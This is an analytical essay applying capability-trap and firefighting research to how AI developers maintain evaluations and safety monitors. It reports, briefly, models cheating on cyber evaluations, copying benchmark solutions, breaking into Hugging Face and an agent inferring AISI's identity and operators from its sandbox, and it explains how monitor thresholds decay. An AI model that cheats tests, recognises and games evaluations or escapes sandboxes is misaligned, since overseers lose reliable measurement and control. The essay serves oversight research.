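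The people who reported these results also favoured the method. Repenning and Sterman use the same kind of simulation in their own research, and Ledet went on to work with other companies interested in the game. They put the value created at Lima at $43 million a year for a cost of $320,000. They give the ratio as 143 to 1, but these figures make it about 134 to 1. The exact ratio hardly matters, because even a much smaller return would have justified the work. It matters more how much of the gain came from the programme, which the Lima figures can't show.

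DuPont's success did not protect the programme. Company-wide cost-cutting eliminated many jobs, including those of people who could have extended the programme, and Ledet took early retirement. A member of his team had predicted that as soon as the problems declined, managers would move people elsewhere and the problems would return.

### When cuts do no harm

Companies that skip upkeep don't seem to perform worse on average, as they should if skipping it always led to decline. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) starts from this puzzle. In one survey it cites, 78% of financial and chief executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Yet most large accounting studies associate meeting earnings targets with better performance, and one found higher later returns at firms that had raised their income by cutting items such as research.

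They explain this with a tipping point. In their simulations, firms divide effort between earning revenue now and maintaining process capability, and managers shift effort towards revenue when revenue falls short. If managers respond mildly, the firm always recovers. If they respond strongly and process capability falls below a certain level, the same response that used to help makes the decline worse. One simulated firm recovered fully from a 25% shock to its revenue but collapsed after a 30% shock, although its managers followed the same rule both times.

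The toy evaluation team also has a tipping point if its manager insists that output never fall below 0.70 and takes the time this requires from upkeep. Suppose an experienced engineer leaves and C drops by 5%, to 0.95. To keep output at 0.70, the manager has to cut upkeep from 30% of the team's time to 26%. That is too little to maintain C even at 0.95, so C falls further and she cuts upkeep again. Output stays at 0.70 for just over six months. By then upkeep has reached zero, so she can't cut it any further, and output halves over about the next four months. If she had left upkeep at 30%, output would have dipped to 0.665 and recovered most of the loss within a year.

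Anyone who watched only that team's output would have seen no problem for half a year. Rahmandad and colleagues think real managers face the same difficulty over a career. A manager who trims the training budget in one downturn and earns praise for it will probably cut deeper in the next, and she can't tell from her past successes how close she is to the threshold. In the simulations, the survivors among the most aggressive firms had above-average returns and very steady revenue, because the unlucky firms that had followed the same policy were already gone.

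These results show that a tipping point could reconcile the accounting studies with the case studies, but not that it does, because nobody measured process capability at the firms in the accounting data.

Software development is closer to the work of an AI developer. In *Capability erosion dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) examined two software development organisations that had similar settings but diverged over time. They attribute the difference to an "adaptation trap", in which well-meaning managers make small adjustments to find the best workload and end up overloading their staff. This could happen as it does in the toy team, where every small cut in upkeep raises output on the day of the cut, so a manager who keeps whatever seems to work will keep cutting.

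### A rich organisation in the trap

In *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, Lyneis and Sterman (2015) studied the trap at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which has few of the usual excuses for putting off maintenance. It has a large endowment, cheap credit and no shareholders. Yet a 2007 engineering assessment found more than $1.4 billion of overdue maintenance there. Between 2005 and 2007, MIT's repair staff spent over 85% of their hours responding to breakdowns and complaints.

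Lyneis and Sterman used MIT's records to test the shortcuts loop more directly than interviews can. They compared work pressure, which is the hours needed to finish all jobs on schedule divided by the hours available, with the number of jobs staff closed per hour. They estimated that doubling work pressure raised the number of jobs closed per hour by about 10%, with no detectable change in working hours. They interpreted the extra speed as corner-cutting, though some of it may have come from honest effort. The mechanics' accounts support the corner-cutting interpretation. One mechanic described adjusting equipment until nobody was complaining and then walking away.

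Lyneis and Sterman then simulated ways out of the trap. An extra $5 million a year for maintenance, about a third more than usual, raised the share of maintenance work that was planned from about 8% to nearly 30%, but the share soon fell back when the money stopped after five years. Spending $150 million a year on renovating buildings for five years also failed, because the buildings began to deteriorate again once the money ran out. Renovating at that rate until 2030 did lift MIT out of the trap, though slowly. MIT recovered fastest when it combined this longer renovation program with extra maintenance and more efficient equipment, and put the energy savings back into upkeep.

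These simulations model one university and were built by researchers who worked on its campus. MIT later borrowed $1.3 billion for renovation and efficiency, and some results came quickly. In the biology building, about $150,000 of overdue cleaning, repairs and recalibration saved about $360,000 a year in energy, with almost no initial setback. More upkeep doesn't always make things worse before they improve, especially where staff have neglected the basics for years. But Lyneis and Sterman published too early to show whether MIT would keep up the effort.

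The case also shows that wealthy institutions can still neglect maintenance, which matters for AI developers that have raised tens of billions of dollars. MIT could have paid for the work, but departments, laboratories and financial aid competed for the same money, and nobody could see how much damage each year's delay was doing.

### Does the model fit an AI developer?

Nobody has published a test of the capability trap at an AI developer. *The Capability Trap*, a conference abstract that looks for the trap in public transport, foster care and health care, says the evidence so far comes mainly from manufacturing and petrochemicals. It presents the idea that the trap occurs more widely as a hypothesis. Researchers have also mostly chosen to study organisations that fell into the trap or escaped it, as *Designing sustainability programs to avoid and escape the capability trap* points out,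 so their cases can't show how common the trap is.

The capability trap model fits training environments fairly well. The same people often build and repair the environments, so more time on one task leaves less for the other, and defective environments damage the product. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments, it accepted lower output in the short term to improve its process, much as the Lima refinery did.

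DuPont's plant produced less when a neglected pump failed. But an AI developer that neglects a monitor can still release its next model on time, even though the monitor may miss more misconduct.

If the toy team's managers measure only the time left for production, 1 − s, cutting upkeep from 30% to 10% raises measured output from 0.70 to 0.90 and keeps it there, even though C still falls to one third. Because no gap opens, nobody has to work harder and the reinvestment loop never starts, so this is, strictly speaking, ordinary neglect rather than a capability trap.

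Skipped upkeep may be harder to correct at an AI developer than it was at DuPont. DuPont's managers could compare their costs with competitors' and see that something was wrong. A developer whose monitor is deteriorating may get no such warning before an incident, and some incidents mainly harm outsiders. Rahmandad and colleagues note that industrial accidents often follow long periods of inadequate investment in training and equipment. Because accidents are rare, managers may not recognise the decline until one happens.

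Ledet's remedy would also be much less persuasive. The Manufacturing Game persuaded people by showing them that output would recover if they persisted. Production staff who give up time to repair a monitor may never get that time back in higher output. They have to be persuaded that preventing harm is worth the time, even though it earns little credit.

Some developers have rules that connect production to the upkeep of safety monitors. OpenAI requires staff to pause a run unless they can quickly dismiss a severe alert, so a monitor that raises many false alarms will delay production. This gives production staff a reason to want the monitor fixed, but making it less sensitive would also stop the delays.

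Evaluations fall in between. If a faulty evaluation makes a model look dangerous, it can delay a release, so people will probably investigate it quickly. If the fault makes a dangerous model look safe, there is no delay to prompt an investigation. If the capability trap correctly describes what makes managers act, developers will probably repair the first kind of fault sooner than the second. Comparing repair times in their logs could test this.

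The comparison is also imperfect because AI developers can often afford to hire, whereas Repenning and Sterman assume that managers have to make do with the staff they have. New people and AI tools could relieve the pressure if they do upkeep rather than add more systems to maintain. Temporary help is less promising. Anthropic's temporary redeployment of product engineers resembles the surges that Lyneis and Sterman simulated, and its benefits could fade in the same way unless someone continues the work after the engineers return to product work.

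Developers also replace their products quickly. In the toy example, a time constant of two months instead of six would shorten the grace period from 2.4 months to about three and a half weeks. Managers might then connect a cut with its consequences more easily. But Rahmandad and colleagues found that firms whose process capability wears away quickly are more likely to collapse in a long bad spell, and competition between developers could keep up the pressure for years.

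A developer could test much of this with its own repair tickets and alert logs. Lyneis and Sterman were able to study shortcuts because MIT's maintenance software logged jobs and the hours staff spent on them. If staff close tickets faster before each release and the same faults come back a few months later, they are probably taking shortcuts. If hours spent on upkeep hold steady through several releases, the developer has so far avoided the trap.

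## Firefighting: how urgent work crowds out prevention

A team can also lose its time for upkeep to trouble in someone else's project. Management researchers call it firefighting when an organisation keeps pulling people off planned work to deal with urgent problems.

*Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) describes "Project X" at a large US maker of recreational products. The project started late, so its team rushed the early work and went almost straight to design. A few months before launch, prototypes revealed serious flaws. Developers worked almost non-stop and carried parts to the testing stations by hand, and even a vice-president helped. The product launched on time, and the company felt good about the effort. But many of the engineers who saved it came from other projects whose schedules nobody changed, so those projects also reached the design stage badly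 prepared.

### Two projects and one staff

Repenning (2001) modeled this sequence mathematically in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*. In the model, a company launches one product a year and each takes two years to develop, so its engineers are always designing and testing one product while preparing for the next. Preparation, such as finding out what customers need, makes later mistakes less likely. But the product nearest launch takes priority. As one project manager put it, "Around here the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch." When time is short, engineers can skip preparation.

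If this year's product has many faults, engineers do less to prepare next year's. That product then reaches the design stage with more faults, and fixing them leaves even less time to prepare the one after it. The damage passes to the next project, whereas in the upkeep model a team damages its own later output.

An invented example shows how far it can spread. Five people at an AI developer test and repair each model before release while preparing for the next one. There is a release every 17 weeks, so they have 85 staff-weeks per cycle. Full preparation, such as repairing evaluations and vetting training environments, takes 30 staff-weeks. The late work would take 40 if every task went right first time, but some tasks go wrong and need redoing. The chance of that is 20% for a fully prepared model and 60% for an unprepared one. If f is the share of preparation the team completed, the chance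 is

p = 0.6 − 0.4f

Repeated tasks can go wrong again, so the late work takes 40(1 + p + p² + …) staff-weeks, which equals 40/(1 − p), or 100/(1 + f). This comes to 50 staff-weeks for a fully prepared model and 100 for an unprepared one. The time left over goes to preparing the next model:

f_next = [85 − 100/(1 + f)]/30

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. In a normal cycle the team needs 80 staff-weeks and has five to spare.

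Now suppose an unexpected flaw adds late work in a single cycle, after which the workload returns to normal. The table shows the share of preparation the team completes for the next model.

| Release cycle | After 23 extra staff-weeks | After 27 extra staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle with the flaw | 40% | 27% |
| One cycle later | 45% | 20% |
| Two cycles later | 54% | 6% |
| Three cycles later | 67% | 0% |
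| Four cycles later | 83% | 0% |
| Five cycles later | 100% | 0% |

The team recovers from the smaller shock but not the larger one, although the two shocks differ by only four staff-weeks. Setting f_next equal to f gives 6f² − 11f + 3 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is one third, which is the tipping point. If the team completes more than a third of the preparation, each model arrives better prepared than the last, but if it completes less, each arrives worse prepared, until the team does no preparation at all. Every release then needs 100 staff-weeks of late work and the team has only 85, so models go out with faults that nobody had time to fix.

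Repenning found the same split in his full simulation. The company eventually recovered from a one-year workload increase of 20%, but with an increase of 25%, it was still firefighting years after the workload had returned to normal.

A short delay could have saved the team in the example. With five people, each extra working day adds one staff-week. Adding just over two days to the cycle in which the larger flaw appeared would have kept preparation above one third. One cycle later, the team would have needed about four extra days, and after another cycle, more than eight. Once preparation had stopped, the team would have needed more than five weeks.

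### What spare time buys

The team's five spare staff-weeks help protect it from decline, though they look like waste in a normal cycle. Without them, the tipping point would rise from 33% to 67%, and a shock of just over 10 staff-weeks would start the decline, compared with 25 for the team as it is.

The team would need more than 100 staff-weeks to be able to recover from any shock, more than it would take to do all the late work on an unprepared model. Repenning notes the irony that a company with this much staff has given up all the efficiency that good preparation was supposed to bring.

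The trap also requires preparation to be very productive. In Repenning's simulation, each product needs 180 preparatory tasks and 1,500 design tasks, and skipping the preparation raises the chance of getting a design task wrong from about 19% to 75%. He cites studies showing that early work pays off in product development, but he chose these values himself. If preparation took more time than it saved, firefighting on one project would not spread to the next. An AI developer could estimate the effect by checking its own records to see whether models that had more preparation had fewer late faults.

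### Symptoms and cures

Managers can't observe the tipping point directly, but Repenning and colleagues found many signs of overload at one company. Staff reported illness, poor morale and engineers working around the clock. One person guessed that 15% of the original manufacturing engineers remained after five years.

Roger Bohn's 2000 article *Stop Fighting Fires* lists six signs of firefighting, which the blog Evidence Based Educational Leadership (2018) summarises for school leaders. The signs are too little time to solve problems, incomplete solutions, problems that recur and set off others, urgent work displacing important work, many problems turning into crises, and falling performance. Any three are enough to diagnose firefighting. The test is loose, because most busy organisations could probably find three in a bad month.

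In the short term, Bohn suggests bringing in temporary problem-solvers, shutting down an operation while people repair it, or performing triage, which means accepting that some problems will have to wait. In spring 2026 Anthropic used versions of the first two when it moved product engineers to security and froze changes to its training environments. For the longer term, Bohn suggests solving whole classes of problems together and training more people to solve them. He also wants managers to refuse temporary fixes and to judge projects by their outstanding problems as well as their deadlines.

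Repenning and colleagues are more sceptical of triage. They argue that fixing only the important faults lightens the load for a while, but the unfixed ones leave customers dissatisfied and put more pressure on the next product. Bohn's advice is still sensible if teams use it to decide the order of repairs and each postponed problem still has a repair date and an owner. In safety work, triage also needs someone who can tell which small faults might let a model escape its sandbox.

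Two other popular responses can make matters worse. Companies may introduce new tools, but overloaded staff have no time to learn them, as engineers at the carmaker's electronics division found. Or they may postpone only the troubled project, which leaves them with two products in late development the following year.

Repenning and colleagues recommend running fewer projects at once, keeping some staff unassigned, and cancelling badly prepared projects before detailed design begins. When a problem appears late, they recommend that managers revise the schedules of all affected projects instead of hoping that people will catch up. They also want a strict cap on the number of projects in detailed design, because they expect managers with any discretion to add more.

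Their evidence for early cancellation comes from simulations, not from a company that tried it. They also admit that advice to do fewer projects rarely has much effect. An AI developer could apply the policy drastically by cancelling a model, or more mildly by delaying a training run until its sandbox and evaluations are ready.

### Why nurses kept solving the same problems

Refusing to patch is hard because most patches are small and conscientious people make them. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, during which researchers recorded 194 failures. Only 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication. The other 166 were obstacles that kept nurses from doing their work, such as missing supplies or broken equipment. One nurse who ran out of clean linen on a night shift took some from another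 unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues, which may have left that unit short. The Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) describes nurses who repeatedly searched the nursery for security tags that kept falling off newborns' ankles.

Tucker and Edmondson found that for 93% of the obstacles, nurses did only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. They drew attention to the other 7%, a figure that includes any attempt to tell someone who might deal with the cause. ISMP's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which describes an earlier report on the nurse research, mentions only one case in which anyone changed the system to make a problem less likely to recur. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift, about 7% of their time, coping with avoidable failures.

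Nurses had patients waiting, and they often asked for help from people they were close to rather than from those who could remove the cause of the problem. This got the job done and protected their reputation for coping. Most of the nurses interviewed on the subject also said they found working around an obstacle gratifying. Incompetence is a poor explanation for these workarounds, because the researchers had chosen eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for good nursing. The problems weren't technically difficult either.

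The study is limited because one small hospital supplied about a third of the observation time, and the observers could have missed problems that nurses raised after their shifts. Still, nurses would have had to raise a great many problems later to change the overall finding.

An engineer at an AI developer may face the same choice. Suppose an evaluation crashes twice a week for each of the 40 people who use it. Restarting it takes a minute, while finding and reporting the cause takes an hour. The report would save the group more than an hour in the first week, but the engineer who writes it would need 30 weeks to recover her own hour. If her manager sees only her output, it makes sense for her to keep restarting the evaluation.

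### Collapse without a large shock

The team in the numerical example tipped because of one large flaw, but an organisation can also fail under many ordinary problems. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) draws on case studies of disasters to model how organisations respond to a steady stream of familiar interruptions. An organisation can absorb these up to a point, but when too many accumulate, it becomes fragile and its own response makes the backlog worse.

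A hypothetical example shows how a brief surge of urgent work might create a lasting backlog. An on-call engineer receives five monitoring alerts an hour. When 10 are waiting, she clears six an hour and the queue shrinks. When 30 are waiting, she keeps switching between them and losing her place, so she clears only four an hour and the queue grows. One busy afternoon could lengthen the queue from 10 to 30, and it would then keep growing even after alerts returned to their normal rate. An investigator wouldn't find an unusual alert that caused the collapse, because the engineer fell behind from having too many alerts waiting at once.

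This matters for systems such as OpenAI's, which aims to notify staff of suspicious activity within 30 minutes. A monitor can meet that target even if its alerts join a queue that nobody will finish. Fixing the causes of false alarms, or adding a second responder before the queue grows long, would help more than asking the first responder to work faster. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Breaking Logjams in Knowledge Work* notes that people have linked overload to several major accidents, including the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Overload was only part of what went wrong in those cases.

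### Promoting the rescuers

Firefighting can also change who runs an organisation. Repenning and Sterman found that companies that depend on last-minute rescues promote the people who perform them. Over time these people fill the senior posts, and they tend to favour others who work as they did. One project leader said they had advanced by delivering programmes under duress.

Younger staff notice which work earns praise. A senior manager told Repenning and colleagues about the occasional "superstar" engineer who forces through a late change and becomes a hero. Others who want to be heroes then learn that the company doesn't value months of routine testing.

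Once people who have rescued troubled projects decide on promotions, the preference for promoting rescuers can outlast the crises that created it. They know from experience what a rescue demands, and many will sincerely believe that it is the best test of ability. It may be a fairly good test, since saving a troubled project takes skill. But a promotion committee can reward that skill without asking whether the crisis was avoidable or whether the same person helped to cause it.

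The evidence for this loop comes from interviews, mostly in manufacturing. Promotion records would be more convincing, particularly if they showed that people who rescued projects were promoted faster than equally able colleagues whose projects never needed rescuing. Repenning and colleagues suggest that companies should stop project leaders from rescuing projects at the last minute. That goes too far for safety emergencies, where a company needs its best people on the problem. Changing what counts towards promotion is a more practical remedy.

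### Release cycles at AI developers

AI developers often prepare one model for release while training the next, so Repenning's basic set-up fits them. The same people also have to support the models that customers already use, which Repenning's set-up leaves out.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test new models for safety, down from several months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The article describes one company 20 months ago, so it doesn't show how long testers get in 2026.

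A current count of testing days would also be hard to interpret, because an automated test may do in an afternoon what used to take a person a week. The share of planned tests that staff skipped or cut short before each release would be more informative. If that share rises after a release with serious late problems, problems with one model may be causing problems in the next, as Repenning described.

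A problem found late pulls engineers off their planned work only if the company insists on fixing it before release. If the company releases the model anyway, the next project keeps its staff and the public bears the risk. A developer with strict release standards may therefore show more firefighting than a careless one. Developers can also move their release dates more easily than a carmaker with a fixed model year. In the invented example, a delay of a few days prevented years of trouble, but a company that fears losing customers to a competitor may not accept even that.

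AI coding tools could relieve this pressure or add to it. *From Preventive to Reactive*, by Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), reports interviews with 15 professional software engineers, 14 of whom then completed coding tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks had security risks but no stated security requirements. One task was to create a way to update user profiles, and another involved an upload function that could mix up different users' files.

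At most two of the 14 mentioned security in their first instructions to the AI (the paper reports none in one place and implies two in another). Only two caught security faults that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the generated code trusted a user ID in the request, which would have let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one he hadn't thought of. Neither years of experience nor time spent with AI tools predicted who would do well.

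Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. In Repenning's terms, this is a shift from early work to late work, when security has to compete for time with meeting the deadline. Their evidence is better for what happens in the sessions than for a shift, because they had no group working without AI, and programmers neglected security long before these tools existed. The setting was also artificial. One engineer said he was satisfied with the result for the study but wouldn't have been in his real job.

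The study didn't cover staff at AI developers. But if their engineers work the same way, faster coding will produce more code to review, and reviewers will need some of the time the tools save. A standing instruction to check for security faults would take very little effort. In the study, the habit of checking for them depended on individual engineers, with no support from their employers or their tools.

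### When dropping everything is right

Some firefighting is the right response to a problem that nobody could have foreseen. Repenning and colleagues accept that companies working with new technology will inevitably find some errors late, and that releasing a defective product can be worse than a frantic repair. The argument is stronger for AI developers, because a new model may do things that no earlier model could. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, it would have been a mistake for engineers to keep to their planned work.

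A team that prepares for every conceivable failure will spend much of its time on failures that never happen, and it may still miss some that do. Spare staff are sometimes a better investment than more preparation because they can respond to whatever failure occurs.

But developers can also use novelty as an excuse for crises they could have prevented. Repenning and colleagues found that managers usually blamed their crises on outside forces, such as difficult suppliers or customers who changed their minds, even though earlier firefighting had caused many of them. A developer could check this by counting how many of a quarter's urgent jobs arose from weaknesses that had already been reported. If most did, its staff are dealing with old problems and need time to remove the causes. If most were new, it probably needs to keep more staff free and to postpone releases when those staff are busy.

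## How evaluations and monitors decay without upkeep

When engineers leave planned work for urgent problems, an evaluation they maintained can keep producing scores for months after it stops measuring what people think it measures.

The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are evaluations with a fixed set of tasks on which many developers report scores. Outsiders can inspect a public benchmark task by task. Developers publish much less about their private evaluations, which may be in better or worse condition.

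### Models reach the top score

An evaluation can't separate two models that both get nearly everything right. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and the differences between them could be noise. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the noise expected in such a gap. They called the result R and calculated an index:

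S = exp(−R²)

An S near 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable on a benchmark. S was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. With 20 effective questions, S is 0.84 and the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 400, S is 0.03 and the benchmark still separates the models well. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, but the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study's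 ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

Some recent evaluations have stayed hard for less than a year. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest score on the older ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

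The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has had similar trouble with its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a much harder replacement in every completed run, although a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

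OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours to beat Zero Energy, a cyber range that experts had spent five months building (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). The fastest run cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

People still learn something important when a model saturates a safety evaluation. If a model can break into a hardened test network, its developer needs strong safeguards. But the developer can no longer use that network to argue that a later model is too weak to be dangerous, or to measure how much more dangerous the later model is.

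Upkeep here means having a harder replacement ready. When a replacement takes five months to build, a team that waits for the first perfect score will go five months without a useful test. Rapidly rising scores and a shrinking gap between the best models are earlier signs that a test needs replacing. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. They found no evidence that keeping the test questions private delays saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private.

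### Answers leak

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a bug report and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to leaked answers and faulty tests.

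Developers often train models on public code, which includes the original fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Google's model could do so when given only a task's ID.

OpenAI first noticed the leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a setting that its instructions didn't mention, and the model recalled from the software's release notes when that setting was introduced. A model's success on a task that can't be solved from its instructions alone is a useful warning sign of a leak.

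To keep an evaluation free of leaks, a team has to probe each new model for memorised answers, replace exposed tasks with unpublished ones, and check that models can't find the answers in the test environment. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

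### Tasks and graders turn out to be broken

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the instructions didn't mention.

Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, a model could fairly score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. The faults had been there from the start, even though three experts had reviewed each task. They mattered less in 2024, when models also failed many of the sound tasks, so the benchmark decayed as models improved, even though its tasks stayed the same.

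OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Frontier models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the 80.3% score, so a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work. On others, models may have guessed what the tests checked for or already known the answers.

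In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person says they had already audited all of SWE-Bench Pro and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. They reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply.

In the widest audit so far, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. In one kind of fault, the instructions require a program that isn't installed. In another, the grader rejects a correct answer because it lacks a final line break.

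Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of major faults, at 42.2% of tasks, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. Mathematics answers are usually numbers that a program can check, but many safety benchmarks use a second model to grade answers. About half of the faults in the safety benchmarks were in the grading. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73% of them. Those findings came from 12 widely used benchmarks, so the figure for safety benchmarks is less certain than the overall one.

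A team can catch many of these faults by running a known correct solution through the grader whenever either changes. If a task has a 0% pass rate over many attempts, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises suspecting the task or the grader before concluding that the model is incapable. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone also has to check high scores to see how models earned them.

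### The software ages

An evaluation also relies on software that other people maintain. Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, managed Inspect Evals, a shared collection of evaluations that AISI and other safety organisations use. Arcadia Impact reported that an update to a widely used software library had stopped some evaluations from working. Other updates can change how an evaluation behaves without causing a crash, so people may not realise that it needs fixing.

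The basic remedy is to record the version of every component and rerun a model with a known score after each update. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the repository's maintainers check new evaluations this way. They expect scores within 5% of the original results and investigate larger differences, which are fairly common because authors often don't publish their exact settings.

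To save money, contributors often run only part of an evaluation, up to $100 worth or 10–20% of the questions. A check that small can miss real errors. Suppose a model's true score is 80% and the maintainers test it on 100 random questions. The result has a standard error of four points, so a correct copy of the evaluation would miss the original score by more than five points about one time in five. A copy that was wrong by five points would still land within five points of the original score about half the time.

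### Test-taking methods fall behind

A model's score depends on the tools and settings that testers give it. When these lag behind what ordinary users have, the evaluation understates what the model can do.

OpenAI was puzzled in July 2026 when its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on two general-purpose settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long sessions so that the model could continue. The score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, agreed that such settings were fair if testers reported both the settings and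 the cost.

This kind of lag is embarrassing for a company on a puzzle benchmark, but on a test of dangerous abilities it could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. AISI has found that giving models more computing power changes both their measured ability and how fast frontier models seem to improve.

A team should suspect that its methods are out of date when users get results that its own testers can't, or when a model does badly on one test and very well on similar work. Upkeep then means retesting with current tools and rerunning older models. Without those reruns, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better setup. This can be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard test, on which that model scored 62.7% in September 2026, cost $26,000. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on that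 score by less than eight points, far less than the jump to 100% suggests.

### Models recognise the test

An evaluation of a model's behavior loses value if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently, as people do during an inspection.

In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. This shows how many clues a test environment can contain, and better models will probably find more of them. It doesn't show that the agent behaved differently because of what it learned.

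Upkeep means removing those clues and making the tasks more like real work each time a new model arrives. Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, such as remarks that a task looks artificial. They can also compare how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. Neither check is conclusive, because a model may not write down everything that affects its choices, and real users ask for different things than testers do.

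### How many hours upkeep takes

The clearest published account of the labour of maintaining evaluations comes from the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a collection that opened in November 2024 and held more than 90 evaluations by September 2025. Their main target was to respond to bug reports and proposed changes within three days. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from autumn 2025, estimates that engineers needed at least 68 hours to meet the project's response targets more than 80% of the time. Fewer than 45 hours were available. Arcadia Impact didn't say what period these hours cover, but the shortfall was about a third, before counting urgent requests or growth in demand.

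The maintainers had asked AISI to fund an increase from 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but budget limits and a new tax requirement left them with 1.2. They said they could no longer work to prevent faults, only respond to those that people reported. Users who didn't trust the evaluations ran their own checks, so several organisations repeated the same work.

Arcadia Impact had reason to stress the shortage because it was asking for money. But its account includes favourable comments from users, and individual grant-makers supplied the $50,000 it wanted. Two of them said that a larger funder should take over. A developer with billions of dollars could pay for a few more engineers, so the sums don't explain the shortage. Everyone who used the collection benefited from its upkeep, and each could hope that someone else would pay.

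### Monitors decay more quietly

A monitor can become outdated much as an evaluation does, but it doesn't usually produce a score that could look wrong. There is little published evidence on this, so some of the examples here are invented.

A monitor's coverage can shrink even when the monitor works perfectly. Engineers connect it to the products that exist at the time, and then another team launches a new product or a training system that records its activity elsewhere. OpenAI extended its monitoring to training and evaluation runs only after its July 2026 incident, and Anthropic's filters missed its contractors for almost a year. A team can look for gaps by comparing the systems that send data to the monitor with those on the company's computing bills, which finance staff keep up to date for their own reasons. A sudden fall in the number of sessions reviewed is also a reason to check.

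Alert thresholds need adjusting when models or their uses change. Suppose a monitor reviews 20,000 sessions a day and raises a false alarm in one out of every 1,000, so reviewers get 20 a day. A new model takes three times as many actions per session, and false alarms rise to about 60. The team raises the threshold until the number falls back to 20, but nobody checks whether the monitor still catches the violations it used to catch. To check, the team needs to rerun the same staged violations after every change, and add new ones when models start doing new kinds of work.

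If the team leaves the threshold alone, reviewers have to dismiss 60 false alarms a day. They may start to skim, particularly if they haven't seen a real violation for months. Warning signs include reviewers closing alerts faster than they could read them and disagreeing more often about the same case.

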